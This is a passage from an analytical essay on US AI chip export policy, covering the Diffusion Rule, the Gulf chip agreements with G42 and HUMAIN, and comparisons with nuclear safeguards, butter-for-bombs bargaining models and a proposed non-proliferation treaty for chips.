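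Validation offered a large reward. In the first quarter of 2025, a single nationally validated firm could hold 80% as much computing power as all the ordinary licensees in its country could share through 2027. By 2027, the firm could hold more than six times that shared amount. Because rewards that large also attract cheats, the menu relied heavily on duties that only cheats find burdensome.

### Sorting by nationality

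Before any of these duties applied, BIS sorted buyers by where they and their parent companies were headquartered. A state can have good reasons to do this. In the earlier illustration, supplying a committed developer gains the state 4 and supplying an uncommitted one loses it 16. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 99% of allied firms, 80% of middle-group firms and 5% of embargoed firms are committed. Perfectly separating committed from uncommitted applicants would then raise the state's payoff by an average of 0.16 per applicant in the allied group, 3.2 in the middle group and 0.2 in the embargoed group. If inspecting an applicant lowers that payoff by 1, the state should inspect only the middle group, supply every allied firm and refuse every embargoed one.

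The list of allies also gave some information about how firms were likely to behave, since a firm in a country that enforces its export laws is more likely to get caught diverting chips, whatever its intentions. But the list distinguished between countries, not individual firms, so a careless firm in France could buy chips after signing a certificate, while a careful one in Poland had to go through the full process to get a comparable supply.

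Firms in the allied group had reason to show they were careful only if they wanted to build outside it. Firms in the embargoed group had no reason to, because no audit would have made them eligible for validation. A Chinese company could not have avoided this by opening a subsidiary in Dublin, since BIS looked at the ultimate parent. Only firms in the middle group could substantially improve their terms at home by accepting inspection, and they could obtain national validation only if their government had an agreement with the United States. If either government later withdrew, BIS could revoke the status of every nationally validated firm in the country, including those with perfect records. That risk made inspection less worthwhile for honest firms.

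The rule gave governments a reason to signal, because they could double their country's chip cap by giving assurances and make validation possible by reaching an agreement.

### For and against the rule

BIS argued that every export of advanced chips or model weights carries some risk of theft or diversion, and that the risk may be greatest at the frontier. It also accepted that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trusted firms abroad had large numbers of chips. It therefore let chips and weights spread in stages, so that governments could study each generation of models and developers could find safeguards before the largest clusters appeared everywhere. Countries in the middle group could still use the best models over the internet and train anything short of the frontier. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would "build a trusted technological ecosystem",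 according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would burden exporters with bureaucracy, stifle competition and do nothing for American security. Nvidia had sales to lose, and its claim about security is too sweeping, because a licence requirement gives the government some information about where chips go. Its worry about competition is more convincing. Buyers facing a cap may turn to another supplier, whose chips American inspectors can't check. But when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, as in 2026, a cap on one country mostly redirects chips to others.

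Partner countries objected to their ranking. The allied group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, although goods move freely among all of them. The European Commission publicly expressed concern about the limits on the other 17.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) presented the decision alongside other steps to strengthen chip controls. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) reports the administration's stated reasons, which were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined US diplomatic relations. Neither reason concerns whether the menu could separate honest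 firms from diverters, which remains unknown. Any firm that had started upgrading its data centres to qualify lost the reward it was working towards.

### The rules in late 2026

BIS at first replaced the menu with guidance. On the day of the announcement, it issued three documents on advanced chips, asking companies to check their customers more carefully, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025). The old text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. The November 2026 rule removed it, along with the small-order route, the allied exception, the controls on model weights and validated status for data centres, as Holland & Knight explain.

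Most buyers outside the 45 or so countries where BIS still requires licences now need no licence, unless they are owned by companies from the embargoed group or rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. They therefore have little reason to offer the United States any verification beyond information about their customers. The Legal 500 reports that BIS reviews applications under the new data-centre control case by case, as it already does for some sales to China.

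A few provisions still give better terms to those who disclose more. US-headquartered companies that file monthly reports are exempt from licensing in the five countries added in November, but local firms cannot get the exemption by filing the same reports. An exception covers preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates. Elsewhere, suppliers can ship more easily to a data centre that keeps good records of who owns its customers, because exporters, according to National Law Review, must obtain those records to show that they did not know of a forbidden use.

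The new rule also leaves a gap for small orders. According to Katten, the threshold of 12 million units applies to a single data centre or a set of linked ones. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence under this provision. Operators already above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), which gives them until mid-February 2027.

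In 2025 Washington offered governments larger chip caps in return for assurances. It now says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, The Vanguard USA reports. It can also add countries to the licence list. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, rewards sellers rather than governments. It provides federal financing and diplomatic support to groups of companies that export American chips, models and services together.

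Firms may also doubt that the November rule will last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously said its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had backed a bill to give it authority over such services. BIS also said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

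Unlike fixed tiers, case-by-case review lets officials weigh a firm's conduct, but an applicant cannot look up how many more chips it would get by accepting an annual audit or an on-site inspection. A firm that would accept inspection for 300,000 chips but not for 30,000 has to negotiate to find out which number is on offer.

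## The Gulf chip agreements of 2025 and 2026

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have both negotiated for American AI chips, and most of their promises in return are about keeping the chips away from China. Each country relies on one national company. The UAE relies on G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser and the president's brother. Saudi Arabia relies on HUMAIN, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and is chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

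### G42 turns away from China

G42 began making concessions before it had an agreement. It had worked closely with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and US lawmakers were questioning its dealings with China. In November 2023 it stopped doing business with Chinese firms, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It also removed Huawei equipment and gave up its stakes in Chinese technology companies. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes these steps as voluntary and beyond any obligation, although G42 took them with American concerns in mind.

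G42 gave up its holdings in firms such as ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. But Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that control of those holdings passed to a new investment vehicle that the UAE's national security adviser also controls.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The US and UAE governments had a say in it, but it binds only the companies, which have not published the text. Chavez gathers from public reporting that G42 agreed to screen out Chinese customers, that a joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and that Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a site in the UAE that Microsoft runs. The agreement seems to cover only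 the parts of G42's data centres where Microsoft operates its own cloud.

### Chips announced and chips delivered

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, days after his administration said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. G42 (2025) describes the first part, Stargate UAE, as a 1-gigawatt cluster that it is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. Press reports said the UAE could buy 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN and Nvidia announced a first order of 18,000 GB300s, a top chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Amazon's cloud division and HUMAIN announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion.

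Chip exports moved much more slowly than the announcements. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reports that in October 2025 the United States cleared exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle but not for G42. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* of 19 November authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Business Recorder reports that an order of that size is worth about $1 billion, and that HUMAIN announced plans the same day to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

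Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, put one GB200, the GB300's predecessor, at about 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, 35,000 chips equal roughly 87,500 H100s, far below the 320,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a nationally validated firm by 2027. They consider exports of tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk, but more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. G42 would pass that mark in about 19 months at its reported quota of 100,000 chips a year.

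HUMAIN had received at least some Blackwell chips by the end of 2025. Before July 2026, G42 had only a "first batch" of undisclosed size, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

In July 2026, BIS moved one of the two countries, the UAE, into the export category that holds close US allies (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies can now receive advanced chips there without a licence. Other buyers in the country still need one, including state-owned corporations that are not on the list. G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it.

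Saudi Arabia still depends on licences. In October 2026 HUMAIN expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In November Washington approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, far more than it had authorised for either neighbour in 2025. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres and the rest to Qatar's state AI company, WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports.

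### What each side gave

Much of what people say about these agreements comes from unnamed officials. The table separates that from what governments or companies have stated openly.

| Part of the bargain | Stated openly | Reported only |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents in 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | 100,000 a year |
| Chips for HUMAIN | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents in 2025 | – |
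| Chips for American firms in the UAE | No licence needed for eight named companies | 400,000 a year |
| Gulf investment | A UAE pledge of $1.4 trillion in the United States; a $600 billion Saudi package | Pressure on the UAE to invest before its licences came through |
| Security and reporting | That "rigorous" requirements exist | No Chinese technology or staff; usage logs, audits and US inspection rights |
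| Operation by American firms | Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42's data centres; Amazon is to run its Saudi AI zone | OpenAI and Oracle to run the main AI systems at Stargate UAE |
| Ownership | G42 and Core42 must become US companies or reapply | Emirati officials' assurances that Americans will own most of G42 |

The role of American companies in running the data centres varies between projects. When Chavez compared the projects in October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent of the Microsoft agreement. HUMAIN planned to run its Nvidia-equipped data centres itself, and neither it nor its American partners had announced any special security agreement.

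The known conditions concern who holds the chips, who uses them and who might steal what runs on them. No published or reported term appears to require G42 or HUMAIN to test models for dangerous abilities before release, limit training runs or report incidents involving models. The closest measure is a monitoring system in G42's data centres. Semafor reports that it can detect changes in computing load that suggest a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. The system could help enforce a limit on training, but no known term sets such a limit or requires G42 to pass on an alert.

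Outside experts have asked for much the same things as the government. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list five protections that a strong deal could include, covering Chinese ownership and equipment, cybersecurity, remote use by Chinese customers, re-export, and regular reports on where the chips are. These agreements, like the Diffusion Rule's menu, could therefore at best sort buyers by whether they will protect the chips.

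### Whether a diverter would have paid more

Several of the Gulf states' most expensive concessions would have burdened a buyer planning to divert chips no more than an honest buyer, so they could not separate the two.

Investment is the clearest example of a condition that fails to separate honest buyers from diverters, who plan to pass the chips on. Putting a billion dollars into American data centres costs both the same, and both can expect a return. A large pledge therefore shows only that the buyer is wealthy. Suppose, with invented figures, that chip access is worth 10 to any fund, and that each unit of investment costs a rich fund 2 and a poorer fund 5. Requiring three units would admit the rich fund, at a cost of 6, and exclude the poorer one, whose cost would be 15. If a third of rich funds plan to divert chips, a third of the funds admitted will be diverters.

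Pledges may not even be a reliable sign of wealth. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that headline investment figures often include projects already under way. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to act on its pledges before the department authorised sales, which would make the pledges more costly but no better at identifying a buyer that intends to divert chips. By October 2025, G42's security already met industry standards and left it few improvements to offer, according to Semafor, though the UAE could still add money.

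Invested money would be a stronger signal of intentions if the United States could seize it after a violation, as with the bonds discussed earlier, but no published term provides for this. The holdings may even protect the UAE's access to chips. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) argues that Washington has a strong reason to keep supplying chips because the UAE has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and AI is largely holding up the US stock market.

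Another Emirati investment went to the president's family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. In *American National Security for Sale*, Senate Banking Committee Democrats list the November chip authorisation among ten policy actions that favoured the UAE after the purchase, and say these actions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. If the stake influenced the decision, the US authorised the chips in return for a payment that a buyer planning to divert them could have made just as easily.

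The UAE sacrificed far more than money by fighting alongside the United States against Iran. Its forces carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. An American official told the paper that this showed the UAE was a reliable ally. The fighting is good evidence that the UAE opposes Iran, but a government that sincerely opposes Iran can still let a Chinese company rent computing power, and an employee or customer of G42 can divert chips without the government's knowledge.

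Removing Huawei equipment is a mixed signal. It was expensive for any company that had built on Huawei, whatever its intentions. But it also closed a possible back door for Chinese intelligence, which a company that wanted to help China would have been more reluctant to close. Moving the Chinese shareholdings to a sister company reveals little about intentions, because their ultimate controller gave up little by doing so.

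Letting American firms operate the chips is a more informative signal. A G42 manager who wanted to give a barred customer time on chips inside Microsoft's enclave would have to get past Microsoft's staff and access controls, while an honest manager would mostly give up some independence. The signal is informative only where an American company controls who logs in, which an American brand on a building run by G42 would not ensure.

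American ownership could also expose G42 if it were diverting chips, since US authorities would have more power over the company and its data. But it could be very expensive for G42 even if it were honest, because the company sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data beyond the reach of foreign courts. US law lets investigators with a warrant obtain an American company's data wherever it is stored, and one political scientist told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would fatally damage G42's sales pitch. Refusing American ownership would therefore be weak evidence that G42 has something to hide.

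In November 2025, G42 and HUMAIN each received permission for 35,000 chips under the same published condition. G42 had spent two years cutting its links with China and had Microsoft on its board, while HUMAIN was six months old. From the outside this looks like pooling, because G42 got no visible reward for having done more, though the unpublished conditions may have been stricter for HUMAIN.

### How firmly the agreements bind the Gulf

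The first argument that the deals bind the Gulf to American terms is that the Gulf has no other supplier. The first deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, which Malaysia announced in 2025, involved only 3,000 chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. Chinese production would probably not meet even Chinese demand. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) explains that more than a year later, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still had no equal for training, and chips from its American rivals AMD and Qualcomm needed the same US approvals.

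AI chips also wear out or become outdated. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that they last three to five years, and consider the threat to refuse the next licence the government's strongest tool. A buyer that has filled its data centres with Nvidia hardware and American software would lose a great deal if the replacements stopped coming. According to Lawfare, Washington could use this dependence to ask for further concessions, such as limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI companies or the replacement of Chinese cloud services in government systems.

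Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, treats the November approvals as a model for other countries. He expects them to tie the Gulf to American technology as its data centres grow. He told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf are now locked in to each other. That makes it harder for the Gulf to leave, but would also make it harder for the United States to cut the Gulf off.

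Critics reply that the United States has been giving away its leverage. Just Security's 2026 analysis finds no new Emirati security commitments in return for the July rule and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It argues that the security conditions, including limits on remote use from China, were attached to export licences that G42 no longer needs. The Federal Register entries for G42 and Core42 support part of this argument, since they name the companies and what they may receive but set no chip limit, security standard or inspection duty.

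BIS kept its separate controls on forbidden uses and users, and all end users of a licence-free shipment must be on the approved list, so Just Security overstates the new access when it calls it almost unrestricted. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* also corrects press coverage that described whole categories of goods as licence-free. But a list of approved companies does not show who rents their chips. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power may not close this gap, because it has an exception for preapproved entities in the UAE.

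Before the July rule, G42 needed licences, so any delay in Washington held up its chips. Now it can keep buying until April 2027 unless BIS intervenes, and the exemption ends if BIS has not acted by then. A deadline like that gives the United States recurring leverage, but the condition attached to it is American ownership, which G42 could meet without anyone checking its chips. If the company applies for renewal instead, BIS can look at its record. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to its status than to restructure the company for it.

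The United States may have firmer control under Saudi Arabia's arrangement, since Park notes that Washington can revoke HUMAIN's licence for a particular product or user. The UAE, which has the longer record of concessions, now faces fewer checks on each purchase. Fewer checks would be a sensible reward if that record showed that G42 protects its chips, but BIS also cited the war with Iran and Emirati investment in the United States.

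The critics' argument also rests on the two countries' remaining links to China. Lawfare reports that in 2025 TAMM, a UAE government services platform, ran on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei's cloud division was helping the Saudi government build a data platform. The venture arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024. These links give Chinese companies a presence in both countries, which makes good monitoring more important. They do not show that anyone diverted chips, since a country can buy cloud services from China and still guard its American hardware well.

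### Evidence of compliance

When the Commerce Department authorised the chips in November 2025, it said that BIS would monitor compliance. No audit, inspection report or finding of a violation appears to be public for either company. The Middle East Institute, which supports the deals, asked in January 2026 for the requirements to be published so that every partner would know the standard. Unless they are published, an outsider cannot tell whether a data centre's owner has kept the agreement, even after counting every chip in it.

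The public instead has mostly testimony from people with an interest in the deals. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee in February 2026 that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions involving China. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reports that Helberg also praised a tracking system G42 had just announced, saying that G42 was adopting it voluntarily and that it could give American policymakers "total transparency".

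In its own announcement, G42 stated only an "intent" to build the system, which is supposed to verify where chips are, log their use and track workloads cryptographically. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says that G42 is now piloting it and that it gives American partners a real-time view of the chips. If the system works and G42 cannot alter the records, it would burden an operator that diverts chips far more than an honest one, and would be the most informative signal G42 has offered. But G42 gave up almost nothing by announcing it. Senate Banking Democrats object that owning the system lets G42 shape the standards for its own future purchases.

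The most serious allegation concerns G42's conduct before the 2025 chip authorisations. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Financial Times report that US intelligence officials under President Biden believed G42 had provided American technology that China used to improve its missiles. The intelligence is not public, but the allegation is relevant to how far Washington should trust G42's own account of its controls.

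BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against smuggling networks. Park told EnterpriseAM that it is unclear whether HUMAIN has anything similar, so compliance in the UAE may be easier for Washington to assess. The officer can ask to see data centres, but BIS has not said how often the officer visits G42's or what those visits have found.

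## Nuclear technology for safeguards: the older version of the bargain

Since the 1950s, governments have supplied civilian nuclear technology to countries that let inspectors check what they do with it. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the exchange in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He wanted an international agency to provide nuclear material for electricity, farming and medicine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes these uses and checks that states do not turn civilian material into weapons.

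The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, made this exchange a general rule. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and members that can help them develop it promise to do so. Suppliers may not export nuclear material, or the equipment to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspections cover the material.

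According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), all but ten states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Five of the ten are NPT members that may keep their weapons, and the other five have joined no such treaty. Each state that made the promise declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors measure it. For decades inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the system. Baker finds no known major failure since, although undiscovered failures would not appear in that record.

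Enrichment and reprocessing plants are the weak point, because they can make reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main nuclear suppliers to stop selling this technology to states that did not already have it, but they could not agree. The Obama administration instead tried to write conditions into individual cooperation agreements (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its agreement with Washington, 16 years before its chip deal.

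That condition reveals more about a country's intentions than most conditions attached to chips. A country that wants only electricity can accept it and buy fuel abroad, but accepting it would take away the option of building a bomb from a country that wants one. An honest country may also refuse, because it fears that a foreign supplier will cut off its fuel or resents giving up a right that others keep.

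### Paying a state not to build

In 2009 William Spaniel, later a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, watched President Obama urge Iran to end its nuclear programme in exchange for concessions. Spaniel recalls in the acknowledgements to his book *Bargaining over the Bomb* that he set out to prove such deals must fail but found that they could work.

His model has two players, a declining state that is stronger for now and a rising state that could build nuclear weapons. In each period the declining state offers a share of whatever the two dispute. The rising state can accept, go to war or start building weapons. If it starts building, the declining state can attack before the weapons are ready or let the balance of power shift.

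Suppose the two states divide 100 a year (all the numbers are invented). The rising state can get 20 without nuclear weapons and 50 with them. Building them takes a year and costs 90, and both states have a discount factor of 0.9. If the declining state never offers more than 20, the rising state builds. It gets 20 this year, pays 90, and then receives 50 a year, worth 450 today, for a total of 380. The declining state's total is 530.

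An offer of 40 a year is worth 400 to the rising state if it never builds weapons. Taking the 40 this year and building anyway is also worth 400, so the rising state has no reason to cheat. The declining state keeps 60 a year, worth 600. Both do better than they would without a deal, because neither spends 90 on weapons. The declining state keeps paying because the rising state would start building if the payments stopped.

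Spaniel (2019) shows in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* that a rising state stays unarmed, even without concessions from the declining state, if it faces a credible threat of attack or if weapons cost too much. In the example, weapons cost too much at 270 or more.

A rising state can gain from making its weapons more expensive to build. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) explains that when building is too cheap, the other side loses interest in offering concessions and may prefer to attack. The cost has to be low enough that the rising state's threat to build is believable, but high enough that it prefers a deal. A later post on Duck of Minerva says inspections make a secret programme more expensive, which lends credibility to the state's promise not to build.

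*Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel, 2016) gives two reasons why such deals can still fail. One is that a rising state that expects to lose the ability to build a bomb will build one now, because it knows that the concessions will stop once it can no longer do so. *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel, 2019) uses this to explain the Soviet bomb of 1949. The United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to threaten a preventive attack, but Moscow feared that it would recover and threaten one later. A chip buyer that gives up Chinese suppliers has a similar worry, because its American supplier can then offer less.

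Hidden information is the other reason. Suppose weapons would cost 90 for a country with nuclear experience and 180 for one without it, and the declining state cannot tell which it faces. The experienced country needs 40 a year to stay unarmed, but the inexperienced one would accept 30. Offering 40 keeps either country unarmed and leaves the declining state with 600. Offering 30 leaves it with 700 if the country is inexperienced, but only 520 if it is experienced, because the experienced country then builds weapons.

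The lower offer is worth more on average if the chance of facing an inexperienced country is above 4/9, or about 44%. The declining state then knowingly accepts some risk of a bomb. This is a separating equilibrium, but the experienced country reveals itself through its weapons programme. A chip supplier takes a similar risk when it offers poor terms to a buyer whose outside option it does not know.

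Spaniel's basic model also assumes that the declining state can see the other side building. Bas and Coe drop that assumption. In their model, one state watches another's programme imperfectly and waits to attack until a bomb seems close. Because the watching state has to guess how far the programme has got, it can be taken by surprise or start a war by mistake.

### Inspections that reveal too much

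More inspection might solve that problem, but inspectors would learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who visits a military base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is why states seldom agree to limit arms.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. Cheating does not pay if

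δ[λ + *p*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here δ is the discount factor and *p* is the detection probability. A secret effort costs *k* per period and succeeds in that period with probability λ. *G* is the cheater's gain from succeeding rather than being caught and punished. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and is therefore the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because monitoring catches it or because its new weapons become visible. The right side is its expected profit from trying.

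With invented values of δ = 0.99, *S* = 100, *G* = 1,000 and *k* = 5, a cheater with a 2% chance of success per period is deterred if the detection probability is at least 13%. If its chance of success rises to 4%, the detection probability must be at least 32%. States that can arm quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, beyond which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than that, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring costs nothing to run and never raises a false alarm, so real agreements face obstacles that the model leaves out.

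Iraq is their main example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies, which knew how well Iraq had hidden things before, presumed the programmes continued. The United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had reason to keep inspectors out whether or not it had weapons, so its obstruction was weak evidence either way.

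Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The arms races in these two settings and a third account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents can block a deal because neither side will accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. The trade-off has sometimes been manageable, though. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

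Some bans require more intrusive inspections than others. A ban on producing nuclear material would require visits to a few large plants. A ban on turning existing material into bombs could require searches of many military bases, for work that states can disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Counting chips in a data centre is more like visiting the plants, while finding out what the chips compute is more like searching the bases. An inspector who could read the computations might also see customers' data and the weights of valuable models. Most data centres belong to companies, which lowers the military risk of inspecting them, but G42 promises its government customers that foreigners will not see their data.

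### Whether nuclear aid screens or equips

In Spaniel's model, the concession can be anything the rising state wants. Under Atoms for Peace, the concession is nuclear technology, which can also make a bomb cheaper to build. If this assistance cut the cost of weapons in the example from 90 to 45, the declining state would have to concede 45 a year instead of 40 to keep the rising state from building them.

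*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) finds that civilian nuclear assistance increases the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann compiled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and tested his argument with statistics and case studies. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

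The statistics alone cannot show whether the reactor or the desire for a bomb came first. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for a reactor, and a threatened government may want both.

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann used data on the same period to study why suppliers gave the aid. He found strong support for strategic motives, such as strengthening relationships with fellow democracies, and very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided suppliers. Suppliers therefore seem to have made little attempt to screen recipients by their intentions. They gave technology mostly to friends, so the record does not test a well-designed screen. The stronger inspections also arrived only towards the end of the period.

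Four scholars replied to *Spreading Temptation* in the same journal, and Fuhrmann answered them in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*. One of the four, Matthew Kroenig, had argued in his own research that the danger comes from a narrower category of sensitive help, such as enrichment technology or bomb designs. If he is right, suppliers can share reactors fairly safely if they withhold the most dangerous equipment, whereas Fuhrmann's position implies that even ordinary civilian help carries a risk.

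A later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that civilian programmes give a country more technical ability but argues that they also create political obstacles, because they attract attention that makes outsiders more likely to notice a weapons effort and give the country more to lose from sanctions. The overall numbers give this view some support. President Kennedy said in 1963 that there could be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Most recipients of civilian help never built a bomb, but this is compatible with Fuhrmann's finding that the help made them more likely to build one.

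The same difficulty is greater with chips, because an AI developer that breaks its safety commitments would do so using the chips it received in return.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge adapts the nuclear bargain to AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set standards and check whether countries' AI regulation meets them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could reform its rules and ask for another assessment.

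Belfield's proposed regulation covers AI models as well as chips. Developers would assess risks before a large training run, protect their model weights, report how they use their data centres and submit models for independent tests before release. Neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor any published Gulf agreement requires such tests. The proposal also goes further than the NPT's export rule, which requires inspections of the nuclear material but not certification of the importing country's laws.

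Belfield proposes building the agreement in stages. Exporting countries would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow, and then security features in the chips themselves. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last stage. All this could take decades, since the IAEA was 13 years old when its members agreed on a model for inspections.

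Belfield expects three objections. First, restrictions encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and rival chip industries, though he answers that export controls already do so. Second, countries without certification may resent a divided world, as many resent the NPT's distinction between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Third, China may see the agreement as hostile, although it would offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the controls in force when Belfield wrote did not.

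Like the Diffusion Rule's tiers, certification would sort countries, and each government would have to sort its own firms. But under Belfield's version any government could improve its firms' position by changing its laws.

### Uranium and chips compared

Belfield compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, because both turn a scarce input into something dangerous. The supplier counts in the table are his.

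| | Uranium and nuclear equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled dual-use item | One to three companies at many steps of production |
| Counting | By weight and enrichment, with measurement errors when plants process it in bulk | One by one, though users can be in another country |
| Dual use | The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but the products differ physically | The same chip can train a permitted or a forbidden model |
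| Obsolescence | Bomb material stays usable for decades or longer | Three to five years |
| End product | Each bomb needs its own nuclear material | Anyone who has the weights can copy a model |

Chips compare well on the first two rows. Because so few companies make them, the agreement would need only a handful of countries to start, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so the controls would not affect most of the industry.

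Dual use is harder to deal with. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspections have to be more intrusive, and when the technology is everywhere, inspections expose more secrets. AI chips present both problems. They are widely embedded, and they look the same whatever they compute, whereas an inspector can test a sample of uranium for enrichment.

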